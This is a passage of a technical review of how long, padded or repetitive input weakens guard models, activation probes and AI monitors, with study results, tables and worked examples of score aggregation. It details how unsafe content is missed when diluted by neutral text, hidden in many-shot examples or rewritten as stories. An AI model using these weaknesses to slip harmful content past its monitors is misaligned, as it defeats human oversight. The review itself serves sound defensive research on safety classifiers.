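For a context of about 16,000 tokens split into blocks of 64, step 2 scores only 256 summaries. Huang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to full attention when the model skips 75% of the context, and speeds of up to about 3.3 times that of a standard fast implementation. The method can fail when a block's summary doesn't reflect the one token that matters, because step 3 then never reaches that token.

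Gollapudi and colleagues applied a similar idea to documents. Partway through the network, their model ranked all documents by attention score and passed only the top 256 to the later layers. With 10,000 documents, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 18.8% on MS MARCO and from 0.5% to 78.5% on HotpotQA, close to the standard retriever's 20.2% and 79.5%. One reason for the gain may be that the later layers again handled as many documents as in training. However, the stored keys and values take up roughly a thousand times as much memory as a standard search index, and the special training weakened the model's general abilities.

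### Shortening the context

Users of commercial models can't change the attention mechanism, but they can shorten what the model reads. Du and colleagues first asked the model to recite the relevant passages, then gave it only those passages and the question in a new prompt. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without filler, it raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the gain doesn't come from shortening the context.

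GPT-4o gained less on a benchmark of questions about long documents. On the harder of two tasks, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. The method requires an extra call to the model and works only if the recitation is accurate. When the open models recited the wrong passages on this benchmark, they did worse than without the method.

Xia and colleagues compared ways of shortening a search agent's context as it works. The table compares four of these methods on BrowseComp with an agent that keeps its full context. It also gives the average number of tool calls and the share of runs that reached a limit without giving an answer.

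| Method | Qwen3.5: accuracy | Tool calls | Unfinished | GLM-4.7: accuracy | Tool calls | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0% | 21.7 | 0% | 33.8% | 27.7 | 0% |
| Discard all but the last tool result at a length limit | 44.6% | 40.8 | 17.0% | 46.0% | 46.3 | 10.2% |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 38.0% | 49.0% | 62.8 | 41.6% |
| Keep three recent turns, drop older results, summarise when long | 48.2% | 46.8 | 17.6% | 44.6% | 50.1 | 12.8% |
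| Delegate parts of the search to sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 30.4% | 44.0% | 65.8 | 42.6% |

All four methods raised accuracy by about 10 to 19 points but used 1.7 to 2.7 times as many tool calls. Some of the gain must come from the extra searching. Shorter contexts kept the agents from giving up, so they kept searching until they found the answer or ran out of turns. Sub-agents worked best for Qwen, the stronger of the two models, but GLM-4.7 did better with a simple summary.

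An alternative to shortening the context is to run the ordinary agent several times. With eight runs per query and a majority vote, Qwen reached 52.7% on BrowseComp, or 62.3% when runs that gave up or ended in an uncertain answer were left out. On the benchmark where the agents gave up least often, repeated runs matched or beat the best context-shortening method for the same number of tool calls.

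## Guard models on long and repetitive input

Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions or write text. Guard models could show the same effects, but each effect needs its own test. Researchers have studied dilution in guard models in some depth, the effect of many examples only in passing, and the other effects hardly at all.

### A passage in neutral text and the same passage repeated

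The main evidence comes from *LongGuard*, in which Chen and colleagues tested 13 open guard models. They took short prompts and replies labeled safe or unsafe from 17 safety test sets and used them to build two sets of longer inputs, at eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words.

- In the neutral set, one labelled passage sits inside text from English Wikipedia. This set has 30,400 inputs, of which 17,600 contain an unsafe passage.
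- In the repeated set, copies of one unsafe passage fill the whole input. This set has 8,800 inputs.

Inputs in both sets get equally long, but the share of unsafe text shrinks only in the neutral set. If length alone caused guards to miss unsafe content, unsafe recall should fall about equally in both sets.

Average unsafe recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% in the neutral set and from 85.4% to 67.5% in the repeated set. The drop was about two thirds smaller when copies of the passage replaced the neutral text.

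Average recall in the neutral set, calculated from the results for each model, already drops from 63.7% at 1,024 words to 44.9% at 4,096, and reaches 32.6% at 16,384. Recall on safe passages hardly changed on average, so the guards mostly shifted towards the verdict "safe" rather than becoming random.

The repeated set doesn't isolate the effect of length, because repetition may also make an "unsafe" verdict more likely. If it does, it offsets some of the harm from length, so the true effect of length is larger than 17.9 points. The neutral text may also make a "safe" verdict more likely than ordinary text would, because Chen and colleagues dropped every piece of Wikipedia text that any of several guards had marked unsafe. They needed this filter to keep the labels correct, but it could exaggerate the fall.

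A smaller test suggests that recall also falls with other kinds of surrounding text, though by varying amounts. Between the shortest and longest inputs, six of the guards lost an average of 41.3 points of recall when the surrounding text was chat conversations, 34.7 points with program code and 33.0 points with Chinese Wikipedia. The same six guards lost about 50 points with English Wikipedia, though that test used a different sample of passages.

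These losses are much larger than those Liu found with neutral filler. One likely reason is that an instruction to look for unsafe content only loosely matches any particular unsafe passage. Nobody has tested this explanation in guard models.

Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the neutral text was on the same topic as the unsafe passage than when it was random, contrary to what Chroma's distractor tests might lead us to expect. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the model's internal signs of risk active.

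### Differences between guards

The averages conceal a wide spread. The table shows nine of the guards in the neutral set.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words | Invalid verdicts, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 79.9% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
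| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 89.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |

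Two of the 13 models, both Qwen guards, can also answer "controversial". Their strict mode counts that answer as unsafe and their loose mode counts it as safe. The full results list each mode separately, which makes 15 rows. The averages above use the strict mode.

Average recall fell monotonically as input length increased, but NemotronGuardV2's recall rose from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Chen and colleagues' description of the fall as monotonic therefore doesn't hold for every guard.

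A guard model's recall on short text is a poor predictor of its recall on long text. The recall of WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen differs by less than two points at 256 words but by 66 points at 4,096 words.

At the longest length, ShieldGemma and WildGuard both had almost no recall, but they failed in different ways. ShieldGemma labelled every input safe. WildGuard gave no readable verdict on about 40% of inputs, and the study counts each of these as an error, whether the passage was safe or unsafe. Software can detect an unreadable verdict and send the input for another check, but it can't detect a wrong "safe" this way.

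*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found a similar spread among seven general-purpose models prompted to act as monitors. The task was to determine whether a stated value, such as an address, differed between two runs of the same agent session. As the sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points of accuracy, while the other five models stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average declined smoothly, but no individual model followed that pattern. The task is narrow and these models are not trained guards, but the result is another reason to measure each model separately.

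Frontier models that serve as monitors also miss more dangerous actions in longer transcripts.

### From attention to the verdict

To find out why recall falls, Chen and colleagues traced the effect of an unsafe passage through three stages inside six of the guards.

1. They measured how much attention weight the last token of the input gives to the unsafe passage, averaged over all heads and layers. The model computes its verdict at this token.
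2. They computed a verdict score, the model's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe".
3. They recorded the verdict. When the verdict score is positive, the model answers "unsafe".

With neutral text, the attention weight on the passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs, and the lost weight moved to the neutral text. The longest inputs were 128 times as long as the shortest, so the passage still received far more weight than its share of the input.

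The average verdict score also fell in all six guards. A guard can lose part of this score without changing its verdict. If the score drops from 3 to 0.5, the answer is still "unsafe". The same drop of 2.5 from a score of 1 gives −1.5, which changes the answer to "safe". This may be one reason some guards held steady up to 4,096 words and then fell sharply, though the study did not test it.

In the repeated set, the verdict score stayed about level or rose slightly in most of the six guards. The attention weight on unsafe text also rose, partly by definition, because every copy counts as part of the unsafe passage.

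The three measures were also correlated across the 48 combinations of guard and length. After controlling for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and verdict score, 0.83 between verdict score and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. Chen and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove causation. Some of the correlation may reflect lasting differences between the six guards, because each guard contributes eight of the 48 points.

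### Heads that find the unsafe passage

A small number of attention heads do much of the work. The top 5% of heads held between 28% and 52% of all the attention on the unsafe passage, depending on the guard. To find the heads that pick out unsafe text, Chen and colleagues compared the attention per token in the passage with the attention per token in the neutral text:

σ = (weight on the passage / tokens in the passage) / (weight on the neutral text / tokens in the neutral text)

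A head that spreads its weight evenly has σ = 1. A head that puts 0.2 of its weight on a 100-token passage and 0.4 on 10,000 tokens of neutral text gives the passage 50 times as much weight per token, so σ = 50. The heads with high σ at all eight lengths are mostly in layers between 40% and 70% of the way through the network.

These heads mostly existed before the guard training. When the researchers ranked the heads in each guard and in the model it came from, the two rankings correlated at 0.75 or higher in all six pairs. But on the longest inputs, the top 5% of heads held 8 to 20 points more of the attention in the guards than in the original models. Training therefore seems to have strengthened heads that already retrieved relevant text, which is one of the better reasons to expect guards to share the weaknesses of ordinary language models.

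### Testing the chain by intervention

Chen and colleagues tested whether restoring attention to the unsafe passage would restore the guards' verdict, which correlations can't show. In inputs of 8,192 words or more, they masked all the neutral text, leaving only the unsafe passage and the guard's fixed instructions visible. Average recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Masking leaves a gap in the position numbers, and such gaps lowered accuracy in Liu's experiments, so the 70.2% may underestimate how well the guards would do with the passage alone.

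As a control, the researchers hid the unsafe passage and left an equal amount of neutral text visible. The guard models still answered "unsafe" in 24.0% of cases. Some correct verdicts on long inputs may therefore not depend on the unsafe passage.

A finer intervention kept the whole input visible and multiplied the attention weight that selected heads gave to the passage. Multiplying the weight by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change in an equal number of random heads lowered recall slightly. This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the verdict. But the gain is small compared with the loss of about 50 points, so either other heads also matter or the dilution of attention at the last token is only part of the cause.

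### Harmless text as a sign of safety

Neutral text might also lower recall because a guard treats a large amount of harmless text as evidence that the whole input is harmless, even if it reads the unsafe passage correctly. Neither the comparison with the repeated set nor hiding the neutral text can rule this out, because the copies replace the harmless text and hiding removes it.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such a shift in much shorter inputs. The study tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, the latter prompted to act as guards. Each guard judged 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with five related Wikipedia documents. Systems that answer from search results combine questions and documents like this.

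Adding the documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across guards. On average, 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. When the guards judged a model's reply to the question instead of the question, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand, and 64% were from right to wrong.

A single document accounted for most of the changed verdicts, and going up to ten added few. If dilution were the whole cause, the extra documents should have changed many more, so She and colleagues conclude that length is probably not the main cause. They also tested 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The documents changed about 14% of those verdicts, but only a third of the changes were from right to wrong. In both tests the documents pushed verdicts towards "safe", which increased errors on harmful questions and reduced them on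 harmless ones.

The number of documents still mattered for some guards. The share of changes that were from right to wrong rose from 55.1% with one document to 94.7% with ten in Llama Guard 4, and from 50.4% to 75.1% in Llama Guard 3. These increases fit either explanation, because ten documents dilute attention more than one does and also give more evidence of harmlessness.

The two studies are compatible, since the inputs in one were far longer than those in the other. A shift towards "safe" that starts with the first harmless document, followed by growing dilution, would produce both sets of results. The experiment that amplified selected attention heads is the best evidence that attention matters, because it left the harmless text in place. No one yet knows how much of the loss comes from each cause.

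Simple changes to the guards helped little. When She and colleagues told the guards to ignore retrieved documents, fewer verdicts changed in three of the five guards when judging questions and in all five when judging replies. But in four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes for questions were from right to wrong. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason at length reduced the changes by only about 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 for replies.

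### Many examples in the input

The clearest sign that examples in the input can affect a guard comes from 320 harmful prompts in Chen and colleagues' study. Each prompt gives a series of harmful example exchanges before a final request, so the correct verdict is always "unsafe". YuFeng-XGuard caught only 10.6% of them, mostly because it gave no valid verdict for 88.1% (about 282). Of the 38 or so valid verdicts, about 34 were correct.

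Length alone probably doesn't explain the invalid verdicts, because the same guard gave them on only 0.2% of inputs with 32,768 words of neutral text. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the examples, which the guard seems to have treated as a pattern to follow rather than text to classify. This would be the same kind of in-context learning that many-shot prompting produces. To confirm it, someone would need to give the guard harmless examples in the same format and see whether its verdicts also became invalid.

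The other five guards did much better on this test set. Qwen3Guard-Gen caught all of the prompts, PolyGuard caught 99.7%, and the remaining three caught 75% to 81%. Across all six guards, average recall fell from 93.3% on the shortest prompts to 39.4% on the longest. Dilution by harmless text can't be the main reason for the drop, since the example exchanges were harmful too. Possible causes include invalid verdicts, limits on input length, and the influence of the examples.

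*Class-RAG* (2024) describes a content moderation system that deliberately adds labelled examples to the classifier's prompt, each with an explanation of its label. Because the classifier is meant to learn from these examples, it could show majority-label bias if most of them have the same label. This is an inference from general language models, and testing it would require changing only the balance of labels.

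### Judging the text in chunks

If dilution causes most of the missed content, giving the guard less text at a time should help. Chen and colleagues split each input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, had the guard judge each chunk separately, and labelled the whole input unsafe if the guard judged any chunk unsafe. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word input but 39% of a 256-word chunk that contains all of it.

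Their other repair sharpens attention in the selected heads by dividing those heads' scores by a number τ below 1 before softmax, much as a low temperature does when a program picks tokens. With τ = 0.5, the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the first section become 4, 2 and 0, and the top weight rises from 0.67 to 0.87. This resembles the log n scaling of attention scores, but it applies only to some heads and needs no further training. It has the same weakness when harmless text scores higher than the unsafe passage.

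The best settings varied with input length, so the researchers chose them separately for each guard and length range, and for prompts and replies. If the guard had already labelled an input unsafe, they kept that label.

The table gives F1 scores on the neutral set. F1 is the harmonic mean of unsafe recall and precision, where precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. The last two columns give the average change over five test sets, in percentage points, using F1 for three sets and recall for the two that contain only harmful prompts.

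| Guard | F1, no repair | F1, chunks | F1, sharpening | Average change, chunks | Average change, sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 50.0 | 77.4 | 63.5 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 48.4 | 79.6 | 75.0 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 53.8 | 82.8 | 75.6 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 80.8 | 82.8 | 82.1 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 80.3 | 85.2 | 83.3 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
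| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 75.9 | 84.4 | 79.0 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Average | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 | +21.8 | +12.6 |

The guards that were weakest on long input gained most. PolyGuard gained nothing overall from splitting the input into chunks and lost 2.2 points on one set of long model replies, while Qwen3Guard-Gen gained little from either repair. Most of YuFeng-XGuard's gain from chunks came from the prompts with many examples, where chunks raised its recall from 10.6% to 100%, compared with 31.6% for sharpening. This makes sense if the examples, rather than diluted attention, caused the invalid verdicts, because a short chunk contains few examples to imitate.

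Using one fixed chunk size gives most of the benefit without the elaborate choice of settings. It raised the average over the five test sets from 61.8 to 82.2, compared with 83.6 for the full method. Chunks of 128 or 256 words worked best on long inputs. On 256-word inputs, the unmodified guards did slightly better than any of the fixed chunk sizes, so short inputs are better left whole.

### What the repairs cost

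Using chunks raised the false positive rate on the neutral set from 16.9% to 29.4%, and sharpening raised it to 21.9%. In this test, 58% of the inputs contained an unsafe passage, but ordinary traffic is mostly safe, so 12 more false alarms per 100 safe inputs would be a serious drawback there. The rate also rises with the number of chunks, as discussed in the next section.

Sharpening lowered the false positive rate on two sets of long model replies, from 26.3% to 20.4% on one and from 24.9% to 15.8% on the other. The method never changes an "unsafe" verdict to "safe", so the rate probably fell because the study counts an invalid verdict on a safe input as a false positive, and sharpening turned some of those into valid verdicts.

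For the longest inputs, the chunk method processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single pass, and sharpening processed 1.8 times as many. The chunk method works with any guard, including one available only as an online service, but sharpening requires access to the model's attention scores.

A chunk also lacks the context around it. For example, the right verdict on a quotation may depend on whether it appears in a news report, and a guard that receives only the quotation can't determine that. Missing context may explain some of the added false alarms, but the study doesn't separate them by cause.

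### A guard that compares internal activations

Input length can affect a guard even when the guard doesn't generate its verdict as text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines a guard that needs no training. It stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples and judges a new input by its nearest neighbours among them, making the comparison in two ways.

1. It runs the input through a language model and takes the vectors of the last token at nine layers. At each layer, the 13 most similar stored examples vote on the label, and closer examples count for more.
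2. It runs the input through a separate sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a single vector, and the nearest examples vote again.

The guard then uses whichever result is more confident, or a blend if the two are about equally confident.

Ronchetti tested the combined guard with two language models of about 4 billion parameters, on inputs of up to about 6,500 tokens, and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect guard scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For harmful content, the AUROC of the language model's vectors fell from 0.742 on inputs of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on inputs of more than 1,000. The combined guard's AUROC fell less, from 0.778 to 0.721.

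One cause was that all the stored examples were short. The vectors of long inputs lie in a different region, so their nearest neighbours are weak evidence of whether the inputs are safe. Comparing longer inputs with a separate set of long examples raised the AUROC of the language model's vectors from 0.554 to 0.722 and left results on short inputs unchanged. This problem differs from dilution because the guard loses accuracy by comparing long inputs with short examples, even if the vectors still contain the relevant information.

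The table shows how each further change affected harmful content in inputs longer than 1,000 tokens. The changes in the last two rows build on the separate long examples.

| Version of the guard | Language model vectors | Sentence encoder | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| Short and long examples in one set | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate set of long examples | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
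| With an encoder that reads the whole input | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| With scores for each 256-token window | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

The window scores use the language model's vectors at every 256th token and average the two highest risk scores. They gave the best result for these vectors, which suggests that a single vector at the end of a long input loses information. However, the best combined guard had the separate set of long examples but not the windows or the new encoder.

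### Errors from truncation

The original sentence encoder reads only the first 256 tokens. Replacing it with one that reads the whole input lowered the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.847. Ronchetti traced the drop to the test set, where the first, middle and last parts of the harmful prompts were about equally easy to recognise. The first 256 tokens were therefore enough, and truncation also helped by making all the texts the same length. The result would probably not hold for inputs in which only one passage is unsafe.

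Truncation did more obvious damage in a second task, detecting answers that a source passage doesn't support. The passage came first, followed by the question and the answer, and truncation removed both the question and the answer from 61% to 66% of medium-length inputs and from all of the long ones. Removing the truncation did not fix the detector, though. Its AUROC stayed near 0.5 even on short inputs that fit completely, because similarity between texts doesn't show whether an answer follows from a passage.

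The language model's vectors did much better on this task, with an AUROC of 0.994 on short inputs, but they fell to 0.556 on long ones. Separate long examples raised this only to 0.607, and window scores lowered it again to 0.562. The windows failed because of the causal mask. A vector from the middle of the passage can't contain information about an answer that comes later, so nearly all of the window scores were computed without any information about the answer. This is direct evidence that input order affects a guard that reads from left to right.

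The audit has a single author and covers two small models, with about 250 to 300 inputs for each range of lengths. The large changes are well outside the margin of error, but some of the smaller ones in the table are not.

### Effects without a direct test in guards

None of these studies gave a guard its whole input twice, so it is unknown whether the gains from prompt repetition also apply to guards. The closest result is from *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024), which describes how to improve the vectors that represent a text by entering the text twice and using only the vectors from the second copy. A guard that compares vectors might benefit in the same way. A guard that reads its instructions, then the text, and then writes a verdict probably has less to gain, because the text's tokens can already attend to the instructions.

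Doubling the input would not reduce dilution, because it doubles both the unsafe passage and the neutral text, so the passage's share of the attention stays about the same. The repeated set in *LongGuard* doesn't test this, because its copies replace neutral text and the test never compares them with a single copy on its own.

Self-reinforcing loops would be most likely in guards that reason before they answer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the two guards that write out explanations, GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning, gave invalid verdicts on less than 0.3% of the longest inputs, so loops can't have been common there. But She and colleagues found that the smaller gpt-oss model, when set to reason at length, ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. They left the model out of that comparison and did not report whether it was looping or just reasoning for too long.

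Whether guards lose count of identical tokens is also untested. Copies of a whole passage are a different kind of input, since the words within each copy vary. Guards built from ordinary language models could well have inherited both the attention sinks and the averaging that cause the loss of count. But a safety verdict rarely depends on an exact count, so it would be more relevant to test whether repeating identical tokens leads to invalid verdicts.

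For repeated claims, researchers would need to measure whether a guard's verdict on a statement changes after it has read the same statement several times. The repeated set has no neutral text to lower recall, which could explain its higher recall on its own, so that result doesn't establish such an effect. In normal use, a guard starts each check with a new context, so familiarity could build up only within a single long input, such as a complete conversation.

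## Probes and the combining of scores across a long input

A guard that judges a long text in chunks produces one verdict per chunk, and a probe can produce a score for every token. Software has to combine these results into a single decision about the whole input. The method it uses, called the aggregation rule, can dilute a strong signal or increase false alarms.

### Diluted averages and multiplied alarms

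Suppose a probe scores each token, and the software flags an input if the combined score is above zero. An unsafe passage has 50 tokens that score +4, and every other token scores −1. In an input of 100 tokens, the average score is

(50 × 4 − 50 × 1) / 100 = 1.5

so the software flags the input. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the average is

(50 × 4 − 950 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.75

and the software misses the same passage. With these scores, the average catches the passage only in inputs shorter than 250 tokens. The maximum score is 4 at any length.

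The maximum has a different weakness, because every added token or chunk is another chance for a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe chunks, its mistakes are independent and any alarm counts, then it flags a safe document of 64 chunks with probability

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

Keeping the false positive rate for the whole document at 1% would require a rate of about 0.016% per chunk. A threshold that strict usually lowers recall on unsafe inputs.

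Chunks of one document share a subject, style and layout, so they are not independent. Suppose 2% of safe documents are about toxicology, and the classifier wrongly flags 40% of chunks in those documents and 0.2% of chunks in all others. It still wrongly flags about 1% of chunks overall. With 64 chunks per document, the software flags about 14% of safe documents, instead of the 47% expected if chunks were independent. But it flags nearly every toxicology document and only about 12% of the others, so people with a legitimate interest in toxicology get far more than their share of the false alarms.

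The effect of repeated passages depends on the rule for combining scores. Copies of an unsafe passage raise the average, and copies of harmless text lower it. The maximum changes little, since copies tend to get similar scores. If a guard classifies each chunk separately and always gives the same text the same label, repeating a safe chunk adds no false alarms, and repeating a missed unsafe chunk doesn't help the guard detect it. Rules that count alarms are the most sensitive to repetition. A suspicious word in a page header could set off an alarm on each of 50 pages, and the rule would count these as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

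### Six ways to combine token scores

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared several rules for combining a probe's scores on Llama-3.3-70B and introduced one that averages the scores in a short moving window and takes the highest average. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed taking the maximum of an exponential moving average, because simple averages over long inputs diluted the signal with harmless text.

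The table applies these rules to the example above. In the formulas, vⱼ is the score of token j and qⱼ is a second learned number that sets the token's weight. For the calculation, I set qⱼ equal to vⱼ. The last column replaces the unsafe passage with a single stray token that scores +4, such as an alarming word in a harmless sentence.

| Rule | Formula | Passage in 1,000 tokens | Passage in 900,000 tokens | Stray token in 1,000 tokens |
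|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ vⱼ / n | −0.75 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | largest Eⱼ, where Eⱼ = αvⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁ | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Attention | Σ exp(qⱼ)vⱼ / Σ exp(qⱼ) | 3.43 | −0.96 | −0.35 |
| Maximum | largest vⱼ | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Rolling mean of 10 tokens | largest mean of any 10 consecutive tokens | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.50 |
| Rolling attention over 10 tokens | largest attention average of any 10 consecutive tokens | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.71 |

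The attention rule works well at 1,000 tokens, but its softmax weights give the passage a smaller share of the total in longer inputs. Here the result drops below zero at about 30,000 tokens. The rolling mean is the only rule in the table that detects the passage at both lengths and ignores the stray token. It would miss a dangerous request of only one or two tokens, though such requests are probably rare.

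### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these rules at Google DeepMind. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe adds little compute because it reads activations that the model computes anyway.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on 3,175 short examples and tested whether the probes still worked on very long inputs. The probes read each token's vector from a layer halfway through the model. The more complex probes pass this vector through a small neural network before scoring it, and they add up the results of several heads, each with its own scores. For each design, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data.

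To make long safe inputs, they surrounded ordinary coding requests with code from public repositories, bringing the average length to more than 900,000 tokens. To make long attacks, they placed a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository. They removed long attacks based on requests that also appeared in the training data, which left 436 of the 2,147 attacks.

Each probe's threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare in practice. The table gives results on the test data. Multi-turn attacks are conversations that become malicious over several messages.

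| Classifier | Short safe inputs flagged | Long safe inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
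| Maximum probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |

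As the worked example suggests, the mean and attention probes caught most short attacks but few or almost none of the long ones. The rolling attention probe, with windows of 10 tokens, missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long safe inputs. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

Another strong design came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one that also relies on maxima. This design had a weighted error of 2.53%, which was not statistically significantly different from the rolling attention probe's. The comparison slightly favours AlphaEvolve because its search used some long inputs as feedback.

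Linear probes may also work better than the study's results suggest. In a separate test on public datasets, the study's linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for an earlier linear method. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes.

### Which probes over-trigger

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the 812 long safe inputs and missed 87.9% of the long attacks. Its problem is therefore dilution, which contradicts their claim that attention probes over-trigger on long inputs (flag too many safe ones).

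The probes that over-trigger are the ones that take the maximum score over the whole input. As a simplified example, suppose the scores of safe tokens are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 4. A safe input of 1,000 tokens then has about a 3% chance of containing a token above the threshold. A safe input of 900,000 tokens would contain about 29 such tokens on average, so a false alarm is practically certain.

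Replacing an attention probe's weighted average with a maximum after training makes the probe over-trigger. The modified probe flagged 44.0% of long safe inputs. One likely reason is that the weights had kept high-scoring harmless tokens from affecting the result, so training did little to lower those scores.

The moving-average probe has a similar weakness. With α = 0.5, the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight, so a few high scores in a row can set off an alarm. The probe flagged 75.4% of safe multi-turn conversations about security. All the percentages for these conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests a sample of only 61. The rate is still clearly too high for the probe to be useful.

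### The cost of long training data

Training the attention probe on long inputs largely solved its problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A probe learns from a vector for every token. If each vector has 4,096 numbers of two bytes (an illustrative size), the vectors for a million-token input take up about 8 gigabytes. The full set of vectors didn't fit in the processors' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out during training.

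The rolling attention probe came close to the same accuracy without any long training data. Avoiding the need for long data could matter more than the small difference in error to a developer who wants to try many designs, though one who is training a single final probe might reasonably use it.

### Limits of the Gemini study

The main limits that Kramár and colleagues give are:

- They tested probes on a single layer, although combining all layers might work better.
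- They covered only inputs, so the results don't show whether a probe could stop a reply partway through.
- They concentrated on cyberattacks. In tests on twelve public datasets without a change in length between training and testing, ordinary attention probes performed about as well as the new designs.
- Many of the error bars are wide, so they don't recommend one best design.
- The probes don't reliably withstand people who adapt their requests to avoid detection. The rolling attention probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

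A low weighted error can also hide a serious failure. In an earlier version of the analysis, a missed attack counted one fifth as much as it does in the table above. The attention probe then had a weighted error of 0.94%, close to the rolling attention probe's 0.88%, even though it missed 92.2% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues changed the weights because so many attacks went undetected.

The "short" attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens and the long inputs had around 900,000, so the study can't show at what length the attention probe begins to fail. All the long inputs were also mostly code, and none of the tests varied repetition.

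### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on every input and a more expensive one on only some of them. In the Gemini study, the cascade uses two thresholds:

1. If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the software treats the input as safe.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the software flags it.
3. If the score is in between, a prompted language model decides.

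Such a cascade can make fewer errors than either classifier alone. Suppose a probe gets 30 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and 24 of those are among the 80 it is least certain about. A language model gets 20 of the 1,000 wrong, including 5 of those 80. If the language model decides only the 80 uncertain cases, the cascade makes 11 errors, 6 from the probe and 5 from the language model. This works because most of the probe's mistakes are among the cases sent to the language model.

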